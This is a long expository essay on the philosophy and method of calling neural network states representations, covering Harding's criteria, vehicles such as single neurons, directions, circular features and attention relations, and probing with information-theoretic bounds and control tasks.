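# What makes an internal state of a neural network a representation

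## What it means to say that a network's state represents something

In the study of minds and machines, a representation is an internal state that stands for something else, roughly as a map stands for a city. Neural network researchers often write that a language model represents grammar, or that a game-playing network represents the board. Philosophers and neuroscientists also use the word about brains. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who has developed one of the main theories, concedes that there is not yet a strong consensus about what representation is.

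In the loosest use of the word, anything that varies with some data represents that data. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example the claim that activity in a network's hidden layers, the layers between input and output, represents the input. In this sense, the claim is true of practically any working network, so there is little to test.

The other claim comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She imagines that someone has trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. BERT wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it failed because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, when it is a noun. Harding expects any real explanation to be much more complicated, but even this simple one could be false.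 The network may have had the part of speech right, and something else about the sentence may have caused the error. To find out, we have to know what would count as representing a word as a verb, and the loose use of "represents" doesn't specify that.

Yetman (2025) says in *Representation in large language models* that machine learning uses the word "representation" so liberally that it no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. He quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into a theory of whatever is "causally relevant to the processing". Shea describes a more demanding use, which reserves the word for internal states that have a relation to the world the system can exploit and that interact in processes serving some task. Representations in this sense help explain why the system succeeds or fails.

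### Inside a network

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The list of numbers, or vector, that a layer computes for one input is the layer's activation.

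Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training uses a loss function, which measures how badly the output misses what it should have been, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the loss down, over millions or billions of examples. Most current language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the network has to give a probability to every token that might come next, so that after "To be or not to" the token "be" should score high. (BERT learned mainly by filling in words that its developers had masked.)

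A network's training objective determines what counts as doing well, but not how the network comes to do well, which is what claims about representation are meant to describe. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot have anything as sophisticated as grammar inside it.

A researcher can read off every number in a neural network, but as Harding points out, a complete account of the arithmetic explains very little about how the system handles nouns and verbs. Researchers therefore rely on two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A property is decodable if some probe can predict it. An intervention is a deliberate change to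 an activation, made to see how the later processing and the output change.

Harding divides the network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns the input into an activation, and the downstream part turns the activation into an output. In philosophical terms, the downstream part is the consumer, because it takes the state as input and acts on it. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as an activation or a direction in the space of possible activations. The target is what the state is about, here the part of speech of "waltzes". The content is how the state represents the target as being, in this case that the word is a verb, and it can be incorrect.

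Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, often use "feature" for both the state that represents and the thing it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two well-known papers in which a feature is sometimes part of the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes part of the picture, such as a dog's snout. The post calls the represented thing itself "content", as is common. But the distinction between target and content matters for the waltzes claim, because there the state is supposedly about the right word but wrong about its part of speech.

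### States of a part and beliefs of the whole

Harding specifies that her subject is representation by components of a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between this subpersonal level and the personal level in 1969. In the examples from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), a person recognises a famous painting, while a neuroscientist may say that one region of the person's brain recognises faces. Some philosophers use "person" for a rational agent who can answer for what they do. Most cognitive scientists mean the whole individual or system, so the distinction also applies to animals and AI.

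Even people can represent something without believing it. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition credit speakers with knowledge of grammatical rules that the speakers could never state. A linguist might have such a rule in her head and believe that if the rule holds, some further claim about the language is true, yet feel no inclination to infer that claim, because the rule is cut off from her beliefs. Stich (1978) called such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Whatever state BERT has for parts of speech would presumably be closer to one of these than to a belief.

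Researchers can also study the beliefs of a whole system without looking inside it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who has the secret role of werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They asked the model for sixteen answers about each case, some of them probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, had to account for all the answers. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to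 95 per cent of the time. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate.

This is decent evidence that attributing beliefs to those models helps to predict what they do, at least in decisions of this kind. It is not evidence that some layer contains the number, because many different internal arrangements could produce equally orderly answers. Inferring beliefs from representations fails too. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that a system could have representations in every sense they discuss without having beliefs or understanding. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) try to connect representation and belief. They propose that an internal representation would need accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use to count as belief-like. A part-of-speech state could matter a great deal to BERT's output without coming near to meeting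 the accuracy condition, which concerns tracking truth.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues divide the range of claims, from the hidden-layer claim to the waltzes claim, into three levels. The levels become more demanding, but they don't regard the later ones as better, only as suited to different questions. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster to mark with a sticker the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some visitors thought at a more demanding level than they published at, and none reported the reverse. The poll was informal and covered only people who stopped at the poster, but it fits the suspicion that people often mean more by "representation" than their experiments can support.

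**Representation as information.** At this level, a state represents something if the state statistically depends on that thing and the dependence is not spurious. Heart rate, for example, represents excitement in this sense. This definition is enough for much of machine learning, where a researcher may want to know whether a layer keeps everything in the input that matters for a task and discards the rest. They can find this out without settling what "really" represents what.

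This level provides no way to say that a state is wrong. Baker and colleagues use the example of someone wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so nothing at this level marks them as misrepresenting it. The level also doesn't single out one content for each state. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, and it represents all of these at once. The waltzes claim can't be made at this level either. If some state in BERT occurs for verbs and also for "waltzes", it carries information about the mixed class of verbs and "waltzes", and it doesn't misrepresent that class.

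**Representation as usable** requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that a later stage could read, or both. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls is normally irrelevant, but it would matter if the rat could climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify the object in view, but in a format that only a complicated decoder could read, so the brain has to rework them first. Researchers usually test for format with a linear decoder, a probe that does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations.

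A result of this kind shows how a system could do its task and where the necessary information is. It also explains why a network needs so many layers. Processing can't add information about the input, but it can make the existing information easier to use. Some responses can also count as errors. If a state's job is to help find other people, then responding to an electrical outlet as if it were a face is a mistake. But the researcher chooses the job and assumes what later stages can decode, and nothing at this level can settle a disagreement about either. The state might also have no effect on the rest of the network, even if a probe can read it easily.

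**Representation as used.** At this level, the state must affect later processing. Decoding can show that the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, carries information about faces. The evidence that the brain uses this information is that electrical stimulation of the area produces face-like experiences, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. For a language model, the equivalent evidence is that changing the state changes the output in a predictable way. Such findings are evidence about how the system works, and they let a researcher trace an error to a particular state. For example, a robot hand might close on empty air because some internal state had the effect that an object would have had.

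Knowing what activates a state and what behaviour it causes can still leave its content open. Neuroscientists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but they still argue over whether its activity represents frog food or small moving objects. Nor does affecting behaviour make something a representation, since a stroke would also alter the snapping without representing anything. Baker and colleagues also point out that strictly requiring a state to be used can exclude too much. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound alone can't yet do anything with its meaning, so the requirement would exclude a state that may become important once they learn the language.

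For Baker and colleagues, the user of a state is whatever process the state feeds into and that performs the task in question, so "use" doesn't require a little person inside the network reading the activations. The user can be the whole system, just the next layer, or someone outside the network, such as a scientist. A successful probe therefore shows that the researcher can use the state, but not whether the network does.

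### Harding's three criteria

Harding's own proposal is for a pattern of activations, meaning the set of activations that a layer produces over all the inputs in a task. The pattern represents a property of those inputs if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

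The last condition is there because of cases like the waltz example. If correct representation helps explain a network's successes, misrepresentation should help explain its failures, which are often what people most want explained.

She calls these criteria building blocks for a theory and does not offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions. She takes them from ideas that philosophers of cognitive science already widely accept, and leaves defenders of different theories to adapt them. So a state that fails one criterion might still count as a representation under some theory. Yetman's looks like one such theory. He gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient, without saying whether they are necessary. They largely overlap with her criteria of information and use, but he leaves out misrepresentation.

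He also objects to tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it equally helps to explain how they get between any other two points in the city, so treating it as a representation for only one trip explains less. That seems right about maps, but it is less clear that network states are this general. A state that matters when BERT judges grammar may not matter when it does something else, and researchers can at least check a claim about one task.

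To check the waltzes claim, a researcher would first have to say which state in BERT is supposed to do the representing. A probe can then show whether the state carries information about parts of speech, and an intervention can show whether the rest of the network uses that information. The researcher would next have to determine whether the state is about parts of speech or only about something that tends to go with them, such as the ending "-es". It makes sense to ask whether the state can be wrong, and whether it was wrong about this sentence, only after that is settled. Claims that a network contains a map or a model of something also require testing whether relations among its states mirror relations in the world. Someone who accepts all of the results can still doubt that the word "representation" adds anything to the causal explanation.

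## Choosing the state that is said to do the representing

No result can count against the claim that a network represents something until somebody names the vehicle, the internal state that is said to do the representing. In practice, that means giving a layer, a position in the text and some part or aspect of the activation there. Researchers need these details to know which numbers to give a probe or change in an intervention. Suppose someone claims that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb but doesn't name the vehicle. If a researcher trains a probe on one layer and finds no trace of part of speech, the person who made the claim can reply that the relevant state was in another layer, or at the position of another word, and can say the same after the next negative result.

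### A single neuron

The simplest candidate is the value of one unit. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text step by step and carries forward one running list of numbers. The training data had no sentiment labels, yet one unit took clearly different values after favourable and unfavourable reviews. A threshold on that unit classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 values. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the reviews were correspondingly favourable or unfavourable, though the unfavourable ones sometimes contained a favourable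 sentence.

Other units might hold the same information as this "sentiment neuron", so the small gap between the two accuracies doesn't establish Radford and colleagues' suggestion that the neuron held almost all the information about sentiment that the network kept. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), found that the other units largely do hold the same information. Deleting the neuron from the classifier's inputs lowered accuracy on IMDB only from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent, and slightly raised it on a set of shorter film reviews. Classifiers that used 100 random units were usually more accurate than one that used the neuron alone.

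These results cast doubt on the idea that the network stored information about sentiment only in this neuron. They provide less evidence about the neuron's role in the network's own predictions, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs and did not test how the network generated text without it.

It also matters when researchers read the state. Radford and colleagues read it after the last character. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each of the shorter reviews, and accuracy fell from about 92 per cent to 52 per cent, close to chance. A classifier that averaged the states over the whole text stayed at 89 per cent.

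### Directions and superposition

A state can also vary along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. A single neuron is the special case where one unit gets all the weight. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024) reports that in a range of later language models, one direction mostly captures sentiment across different tasks, and that intervening on it affects the output.

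Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* when a single neuron is a better candidate for a representation than other directions in a layer. In many layers, a fixed function acts on each unit separately, which gives features some reason to line up with units. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's entrance, have no such function. Someone could scramble all their coordinates and undo the scrambling in the next set of weights without changing the network's outputs, so a single coordinate there is no better a candidate than any other direction.

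Even where units are special, there may be too few of them to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to describe a layer storing more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, in directions 72 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

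Suppose each feature's direction has length one and only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. We read off a feature by measuring how far the state extends along that feature's direction. This gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. If we subtract 0.31 from every reading and set any negative results to zero, only the first feature's reading is above zero.

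The method fails when the first and third features are both present at full strength. Their directions sum to exactly the direction of the second, so the readout wrongly indicates the second feature instead of the two that are present. If features are rare, such collisions are rare too, and storing five features instead of two may be worth the occasional error.

Suppose the first direction lies along one of the two units. That unit responds to all five features to some degree, so its value alone is weak evidence of which one is present. Elhage and colleagues think superposition may explain why many neurons in real networks are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things), though they are unsure how far their toy results generalise. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition.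 If two features have perpendicular directions that run diagonally to the two units, both units respond to both features, even though there are no more features than units.

Some researchers still look for features in individual coordinates. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) proposes that a feature is a set of coordinates with a consistent pattern of plus and minus signs, which requires no learned direction. When every magnitude was replaced by one, leaving only the signs, top-five accuracy at next-token prediction was still 60 to 93 per cent. The signs therefore carry a lot of information, but the sentiment neuron is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the magnitudes don't matter.

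### Circles of weekdays and months

Some candidates need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. Day number *a* sits roughly at the point (cos 2π*a*/7, sin 2π*a*/7), so Sunday is next to Monday, whereas on a line running from Monday to Sunday they would be at opposite ends.

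To distinguish a circular feature from two separate directions that happen to form a circle when plotted together, Engels and colleagues define a feature as irreducible if no shift and rotation of the coordinates can split it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. Their examples of features that can be split are latitude and longitude, which might split in the first way, and dog breeds, which would split in the second if each breed has its own direction. A circle can't be split in either way. Knowing a point's horizontal position on the circle leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates are not independent.

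They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of 49 weekday problems right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

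In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the answer by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February. The addition happens around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

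They also copied part of the activation from one prompt into another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from questions about months into addition prompts, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. A circle of twelve months would put 9 and 21 at the same point, so it can't be the vehicle for this step.

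At that step, the model has a set of smaller circles for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10, for example, gives the last digit of the sum. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the relevant part of the layer, help to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

This can be consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the state at the word for the day or month, before the addition. The month circle could well supply one of the inputs to the calculation even if the calculation happens elsewhere.

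Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report a similarly fragmented code for ordinary numbers. They noticed that language models' errors on numerical problems are often scattered across the digits of the answer rather than clustered around its value. Their probes and interventions suggest that the models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. A researcher who looked only for a single direction that orders numbers by value, with 348 just after 347, would be looking for the wrong kind of vehicle.

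It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is really a circle, because researchers have only seven average points and draw the curve that joins them. Engels and colleagues found evidence that the curve between the points is meaningful, since phrases like "very late on Monday" moved the state towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

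Equal steps around the curve at layer 2 also had unequal effects, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the state mostly moved from one of them towards the centre, rather than around the curve to the other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to sit in a circle. I expect days to be a favourable case for that conclusion, since there are only seven, and they leave open whether a continuous quantity such as colour would behave differently.

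### Patterns before single activations

So far it may sound as if one activation, at the right place, could be the vehicle by itself. Harding argues that it can't be, at least not in the first instance. The information that activations **h** carry about a property **Z** is standardly

I(**Z**; **h**) = H(**Z**) − H(**Z** | **h**),

where H(**Z**) measures the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(**Z** | **h**) the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the activation is known. If **h** has only one possible value, learning it rules nothing out. The two terms are equal and the information is zero.

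The list of numbers that BERT computes for "waltzes" carries information only because BERT would have computed different numbers for other words, and because there is some way of decoding the differences. Harding therefore treats the pattern of activations over all the inputs in a task as the primary vehicle, and holds that a single activation carries information only relative to a decoding, such as a successful probe. She measures the information in a single activation by how certain the probe's answer is, whether or not the answer is correct. By this measure, the activation for "waltzes" could be highly informative even if the probe wrongly classifies the word as a verb with high confidence.

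The weekday experiments give a concrete example. In web text, activations for the same day were scattered so widely across the circle's plane that the scatter was comparable to the distance between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. The scatter fell by almost two thirds, and seven clear clusters appeared. The surrounding text had been shifting all the days together, so in that plane a point meant little without the points for the alternatives. (The model itself never sees the six alternatives, so if it reads the day from this plane, it needs some other way to allow for the context.)

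A pattern can also carry several contents at once. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) averaged the language model DeepSeek-V3's activations over sentences with the same syntactic structure, and separately over sentences with the same meaning. Subtracting the syntactic average from a sentence's vector strongly affected its similarity to sentences with matching syntax, and subtracting the semantic average strongly affected its similarity to sentences with matching meaning. The vector therefore carried both kinds of information, at least partly in a form that subtraction can alter.

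An activation that carries two kinds of information can count as one vehicle or two, depending on how finely we divide it. In Llama's weekday activations, clock time varies mainly along an axis nearly perpendicular (88 degrees) to the plane of the days, so we can easily count two vehicles in one activation. Separate vehicles are harder to pick out in the pentagon, because its directions are not perpendicular and a change along one alters the readings for the others.

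### Relations and weights

In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, the state that does the representing may not be any single activation. Attention heads turn the activation at each token into a "query" and a "key", then compare one token's query with another's key to determine how much information passes between the tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks this comparison down into small subspaces and traces high attention scores to features that line up in them. Someone who examined only the query or only the key would miss this match.

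Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that such relations are themselves vehicles, because attention heads compute them and later processing acts on the result. Recurrent networks like the one with the sentiment neuron compress what they have read into a single state and have no operation that compares the vectors for different words. The distances between those vectors still exist, but the network cannot use them.

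Mallory also separates what a network's weights store from what its activations carry. Once training ends, the weights are the same for every input, so by Harding's argument they can't carry information about whether this particular "waltzes" is a noun. They are better candidates for standing knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which roughly requires a single causal structure behind a whole family of performances. An ordinary probe can't detect knowledge stored in the weights, because it works only on states that differ between inputs. A researcher would have to change the weights or compare networks with different ones.

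### Several vehicles and several formats

Mallory concludes that a network can have several kinds of vehicle at once and that these can have different formats. A format is the way a system of vehicles is organised. In a nominal format, the vehicles are only labels. The arbitrary number that identifies a token in a model's vocabulary would be an example, since tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have anything in common. In an analogue format, the arrangement of the vehicles mirrors some arrangement in the world. Mallory reserves "structural representation" for cases where the processing also uses the relations between vehicles.

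He also distinguishes between how many ways a medium can vary and how many of those the processing is sensitive to. That seems to me the right way to describe the weekday circle. The state can be anywhere around the circle, but the later layers seem to respond mainly to which of seven regions it is in.

Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, contrast Mallory's view with that of Colin Klein, who argues that language models can represent complex structures but that their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours. There is a case for looking for simple formats first. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, for which directions are the natural format, and they suspect that non-linear codes are generally inefficient. Even the circles lie in flat, low-dimensional subspaces, so a search for small groups of directions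 can find them.

But if Mallory is right, researchers who search only single directions can establish only that no single direction did the representing. They could miss a match between a query and a key, or mistake one coordinate of a circle for the whole circle. Widening the search creates another problem, because with enough freedom over what counts as a vehicle, researchers can find almost any property somewhere in a large network. For a fair test, they therefore have to fix the kind of vehicle, and the inputs over which it varies, before they see the results.

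## Testing whether the state carries the information

If BERT's activations at some layer didn't vary with part of speech, later layers couldn't use them to process "waltzes" differently as a noun than as a verb. So once a researcher has named a vehicle, the next step is to show that it carries information about the property. Researchers usually do this with probes, but they disagree about what a successful probe shows, partly because philosophers and engineers define "information" differently.

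### Dretske's account of information

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), wanted information to be an objective thing that would exist even if nobody were there to interpret it. As he puts the definition in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

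where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. It follows that information can't be false. If the tank is empty, no reading carries the information that it has petrol in it.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that something is F (with probability 0.91) and the information that it is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, because the joint probability may be below 0.9. Second, information could disappear along a chain of copies. If each link has a probability of 0.91, the end-to-end probability may fall below 0.9, even though no single link lost the information. Third, he tied information to knowledge. If someone draws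 a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we can't know that it is red just from what was in the bag.

The probability also has to rest on a lawful connection. Suppose that whenever Ann calls Bob, Carl calls Dana by pure coincidence. Dana's ringing phone then carries no information about what Ann is doing. Likewise, a thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be equally warm. The reading would have been different if its own room had been colder, but not if only the other room had been.

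Few real signals meet Dretske's standard of perfect correlation. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that Geiger counters always miss some particles and register some that aren't there, yet it would be absurd to say that experiments with them convey no information. He also expected information to be lost along a chain, since copying introduces errors. Dretske answered such worries by holding certain background conditions fixed, for example that the spring in a gauge isn't about to break. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, doubts that this is enough, because even a doorbell with faultless wiring is an imperfect sign of a visitor if children sometimes ring it and run away. He reports that by 1988 Dretske required the correlation to be only "non-accidental" rather than "lawful", but still required it to be perfect. On Scarantino's own theory, a signal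 carries information about something if it changes the probability of that thing at all.

Research on neural networks uses something close to this weaker notion, as Baker and colleagues do at the first of their three levels. That seems the right choice for networks, because a state that predicts part of speech 90 per cent of the time is worth knowing about, even though by Dretske's definition it might never carry the information that a word is a verb.

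His demand for a lawful connection still matters because some correlations are accidental. A network computes its activations from its input, so that link is lawful, and the accidental correlations are usually in the researcher's data. If every word ending in "-es" in a sample happened to be a verb, a state that depended only on the ending would appear to be informative about verbs. No statistic calculated from that sample could reveal the problem. The researcher would need other sentences, in which some words ending in "-es" are not verbs.

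### How a probe's loss gives a lower bound

The information that activations carry about a property, I(**Z**; **h**) = H(**Z**) − H(**Z** | **h**), is called mutual information. Its first term, the entropy of the property, is

H(**Z**) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. A yes/no property whose answers are equally common has an entropy of 1 bit. This term is easy to estimate by counting labels. The second term requires the true probability of each label given each activation, which nobody knows. A probe supplies a guess, *q*(*z* | **h**), and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ *q* for the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

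loss = H(**Z** | **h**) + the average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones.

The divergence is never negative, so the loss can't be smaller than H(**Z** | **h**). If we subtract the loss in place of H(**Z** | **h**), we may take away too much but never too little, and therefore

I(**Z**; **h**) ≥ H(**Z**) − loss.

Suppose a probe for a balanced yes/no property, which has 1 bit of entropy, always gives one of the answers a probability of 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its average loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the state carries at least 0.53 bits about the property. If a second probe reads the same state and is right just as often, but gives its answers a probability of 99 per cent, each mistake adds much more to the loss. The loss rises to about 0.68 bits and the lower bound falls to 0.32 bits. The state carries the same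 information in both cases, but the second probe gives a weaker bound because it is overconfident.

A probe that does no better than guessing has a loss of 1 bit and guarantees nothing. This makes probing a one-sided test. A good probe shows that the information is there, but a bad one may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong kind of probe or trained it on too little data. (The bound is also exact only for the loss over all possible inputs, which researchers estimate from a test set that the probe didn't see in training.)

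Pimentel and colleagues labelled English words with sixteen parts of speech, and the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their probe on a multilingual version of BERT predicted the labels with a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carried an estimated 3.38 bits or more of information about part of speech.

These figures are averages, and Dretske objected that an average shows how much information signals carry but not which information any of them carries. Scarantino gets closer to individual signals with the measure log₂ [P(*z* | *h*) / P(*z*)]. If an activation raises the probability of "verb" from 0.5 to 0.9, it carries 0.85 bits about the word's being a verb and −2.32 bits about its not being one. Averaging these, weighted by their new probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.53 bits again.

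### Control tasks and untrained networks

Suppose a probe predicts part of speech from BERT's activations with high accuracy. One explanation is that the activations already distinguish nouns from verbs. Another is that they only identify which word is present, and the probe itself learned from its training data which words are usually nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how well a probe can learn a task by itself. They trained probes on the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and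 memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real task. The large one could also learn nearly all of the arbitrary tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is poor evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced the probe's accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way of restraining probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective.

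Hewitt and Liang also found that the large probe often mislabelled the "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined the final "-s" with the signs of a name, two clues that ELMo itself had not put together. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

A second kind of baseline replaces the network instead of the labels. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through a network with random weights, and a linear probe still reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on part of speech, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer. By accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing at that layer. But selectivity was higher on the trained layer, at 31.4 compared with 20.6 on the random one. They take this to mean that individual words were harder to identify in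 the trained layer, so the probe had to rely on something else.

Probes do surprisingly well on untrained networks because random weights mostly scramble the input without erasing it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to read chemical properties from the activations of a network trained to generate molecules. The probes scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. For molecular size and weight, they scored slightly better on the untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed something that these probes didn't detect.

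For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained network's performance with that of random networks with the same architecture, rather than with guessing. The paper compares BERT with 100 copies that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. On a test of spatial information, BERT did only slightly better than the copies, but by the final layers the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

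The same caution applies to other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic interpretability scores for these features were broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

### The argument that a layer adds no information

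Pimentel and colleagues argue that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, there is no difference between a probe that reads the information and one that learns the task itself. Any probe that predicts part of speech from the activations shows that the activations contain enough information to predict it. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound on the mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe researchers can build, however complex.

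They also object to control tasks. A control task gives "love" the same tag every time, although in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, and the ideal way to solve the task is to memorise the tags. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. On "Systems", they say the way to fix a probe's mistakes is to use a better probe.

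But their position implies, as they point out, that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does, provided no two sentences ever produce exactly the same activations. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no function of some data can contain more information about anything than the data did. BERT's activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They can't contain less either, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them. We know all this before training any probe, so we would learn only about English, not BERT, from a perfect one.

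The assumption that activations are unique is mild because a layer has a vast number of possible states. It would normally hold even in an untrained network.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. BERT's activations determine which word is present, so in theory they contain at least as much information about part of speech as the word's fixed vector does. Yet in six of the eleven languages tested, the estimate of that information was lower for BERT than for fastText. For dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words and depend more on the sentence, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, but by 12 per cent at most.

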